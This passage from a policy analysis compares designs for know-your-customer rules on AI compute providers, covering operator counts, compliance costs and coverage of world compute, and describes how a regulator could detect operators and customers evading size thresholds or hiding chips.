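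Sales records can reveal a new operator before it has installed its chips or found its first customer. They can also expose an operator that has bought 5,000 chips and registered only 500. But they don't show who rents the chips, and they become unreliable when distributors and server makers resell chips. Nvidia's figures for Megaspeed, for example, were missing 50,000 chips. Distributors and server makers would therefore have to report their own sales, and operators would have to report any used chips they sold.

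A company may install chips it designed itself, such as Google's TPUs, without ever selling them. Google would therefore have to report the chips it installed as well as those it sold.

### Three designs compared

The table compares a rule for the five hyperscalers with two rules based on fleet size. It assumes that a group of governments can bind every operator outside China and that every bound operator has full identification duties. The number of hyperscalers is a count, the coverage figures are estimates for the end of 2025, and the numbers of operators in the second and third rows are rough judgments.

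| Operators bound | Number | Share of world compute | Yearly cost at $93,500 each | Set-up cost at $1 million each | Likely leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five hyperscalers | 5 | 71% (estimate) | $0.5 million | $5 million | High: CoreWeave, SpaceX and every other neocloud are outside |
| Every operator able to supply 32,500 H100s | 15–40 (estimate) | 80–90% (estimate) | $1.4–3.7 million | $15–40 million | Moderate: customers can run more slowly or split their work |
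| Every operator above 758 H100e | 150–250 that rent out chips (estimate), plus others that don't | 90–95% (estimate) | $14–23 million | $150–250 million | Low, apart from false identities, GPU marketplaces and operators that hide |

The range of 15 to 40 for the second rule starts with the seven largest owners and Tesla. It also allows for some of the next 15 neoclouds, telecoms companies, state-backed projects and businesses that buy their own chips. The number could not exceed about 110, because the owners outside China and the top seven had only 3.4 million H100e between them.

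The estimate for the third rule adjusts SemiAnalysis's count of 209 providers for resellers, very small firms and missing operators. An unknown number of companies own more than 758 H100e for their own use. These companies would have to register but would have no customers to identify, so the cost columns leave them out.

The first rule would take little work to enforce, but it would leave about 4.8 million H100e outside China uncovered. In theory, that is enough for almost 150 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP each, and some of the excluded operators could each host several. The second rule would cover most of this compute by adding 10 to 35 companies. A regulator worried about four-month runs would need the lower cutoff of 24,400 H100e.

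The third rule adds more than a hundred companies for at most 15 percentage points of coverage. It would make sense mainly for a regulator concerned about even small amounts of compute, as US officials are when the customers are Chinese. The November rule counts only chips serving companies from restricted countries, so applying its threshold to a provider's whole fleet would cover many clouds that have no such customers.

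The regulator could make the third rule much cheaper by giving the smaller operators lighter duties. Suppose it bound 250 operators, with full duties for the largest 40 and a registration form costing at most $2,800 a year for the other 210:

40 × $93,500 + 210 × $2,800 ≈ $4.3 million a year

Imposing full duties on all 250 providers would cost about $23 million. Under lighter duties, the 210 smaller providers would have to identify a customer only when its use passed the reporting threshold, and they could use a larger company's identity check.

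The regulator would also need enough staff to use the information. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition noted that the government had planned on only two full-time employees to monitor compliance with the 2024 proposal. If each inspected one company a week, they would take about two and a half years to visit 250. Egan and Heim report that the 2024 federal budget gave the agency that enforces US banks' customer checks $229 million, including money for 350 staff. A compute regulator would have far fewer companies to oversee but would probably need more than two people.

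All these counts will go up. If the world had about 53 million H100e by the end of 2026, more operators would be above both fleet cutoffs than the table shows.

### Signs that a design is failing

A size cutoff gives companies a reason to stop growing just below it, or to split in two. A regulator with a cutoff of 32,500 H100e could check for this by comparing the number of operators between 27,500 and 32,500 with the number between 32,500 and 37,500. The lower group should normally be slightly larger, because small operators outnumber big ones. Ten operators below the cutoff and one above it would be suspicious, especially if several of the ten had the same owner.

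So few operators are near the cutoff that this pattern could also be chance. Customer records would give better evidence because there are many more customers. If many accounts stopped at 6.9 million H100-hours, just under the reporting threshold, that would suggest customers were avoiding reports, much as some bank customers keep depositing $9,900 in cash to avoid the reports required above $10,000.

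The November rule could produce a similar pattern among data centers. An operator that disconnected three sites and then rented 700 H100s at each to the same Chinese company would probably be avoiding the limit.

To find hidden operators, the regulator can compare suppliers' sales records with the register:

unexplained chips = chips sold − chips registered − chips awaiting installation − chips exported or retired

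Suppose suppliers sold 100,000 H100s in a country. Operators have registered 70,000, another 15,000 are in warehouses, and exporters have shipped 5,000 abroad. The remaining 10,000 could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 290 days if one company had them all. Some gap is normal because companies may report late. The regulator should investigate if the gap lasts more than a few months or if most of the missing chips went through one distributor.

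A report that shows nothing of concern can also be a reason to look closer. The 2024 proposal would have made providers report how often they failed to verify a foreign customer and how many accounts they refused. A provider that checks a thousand customers a year and reports no failures or refusals may not be checking them properly. Similarly, an operator that has rented out all of its 30,000 H100s but reports no large customers would need at least 13 customers, each below the threshold of about 2,430 chips. That is possible, but the regulator should ask for the customer list to confirm it.

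The regulator may be able to tell from prices whether customers are switching clouds to avoid the rule. Less reliable clouds normally have to charge less. If less reliable clouds outside the rule begin to charge more than better ones inside it, some customers may be paying to stay anonymous. A chip shortage could have the same effect, so the regulator would also need to check whether the regulated clouds had spare capacity.

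A design can also fail because its duties are too heavy. Small clouds might close, move abroad or refuse all foreign customers because they can't afford the checks. The Coalition warned that American companies would lose business to foreign competitors that didn't have to comply. Some small clouds will disappear anyway as the industry consolidates, so a regulator should compare companies just above the cutoff with similar companies just below it. If the companies above the cutoff are closing or losing foreign customers much faster, the duties are probably too expensive for companies of that size.
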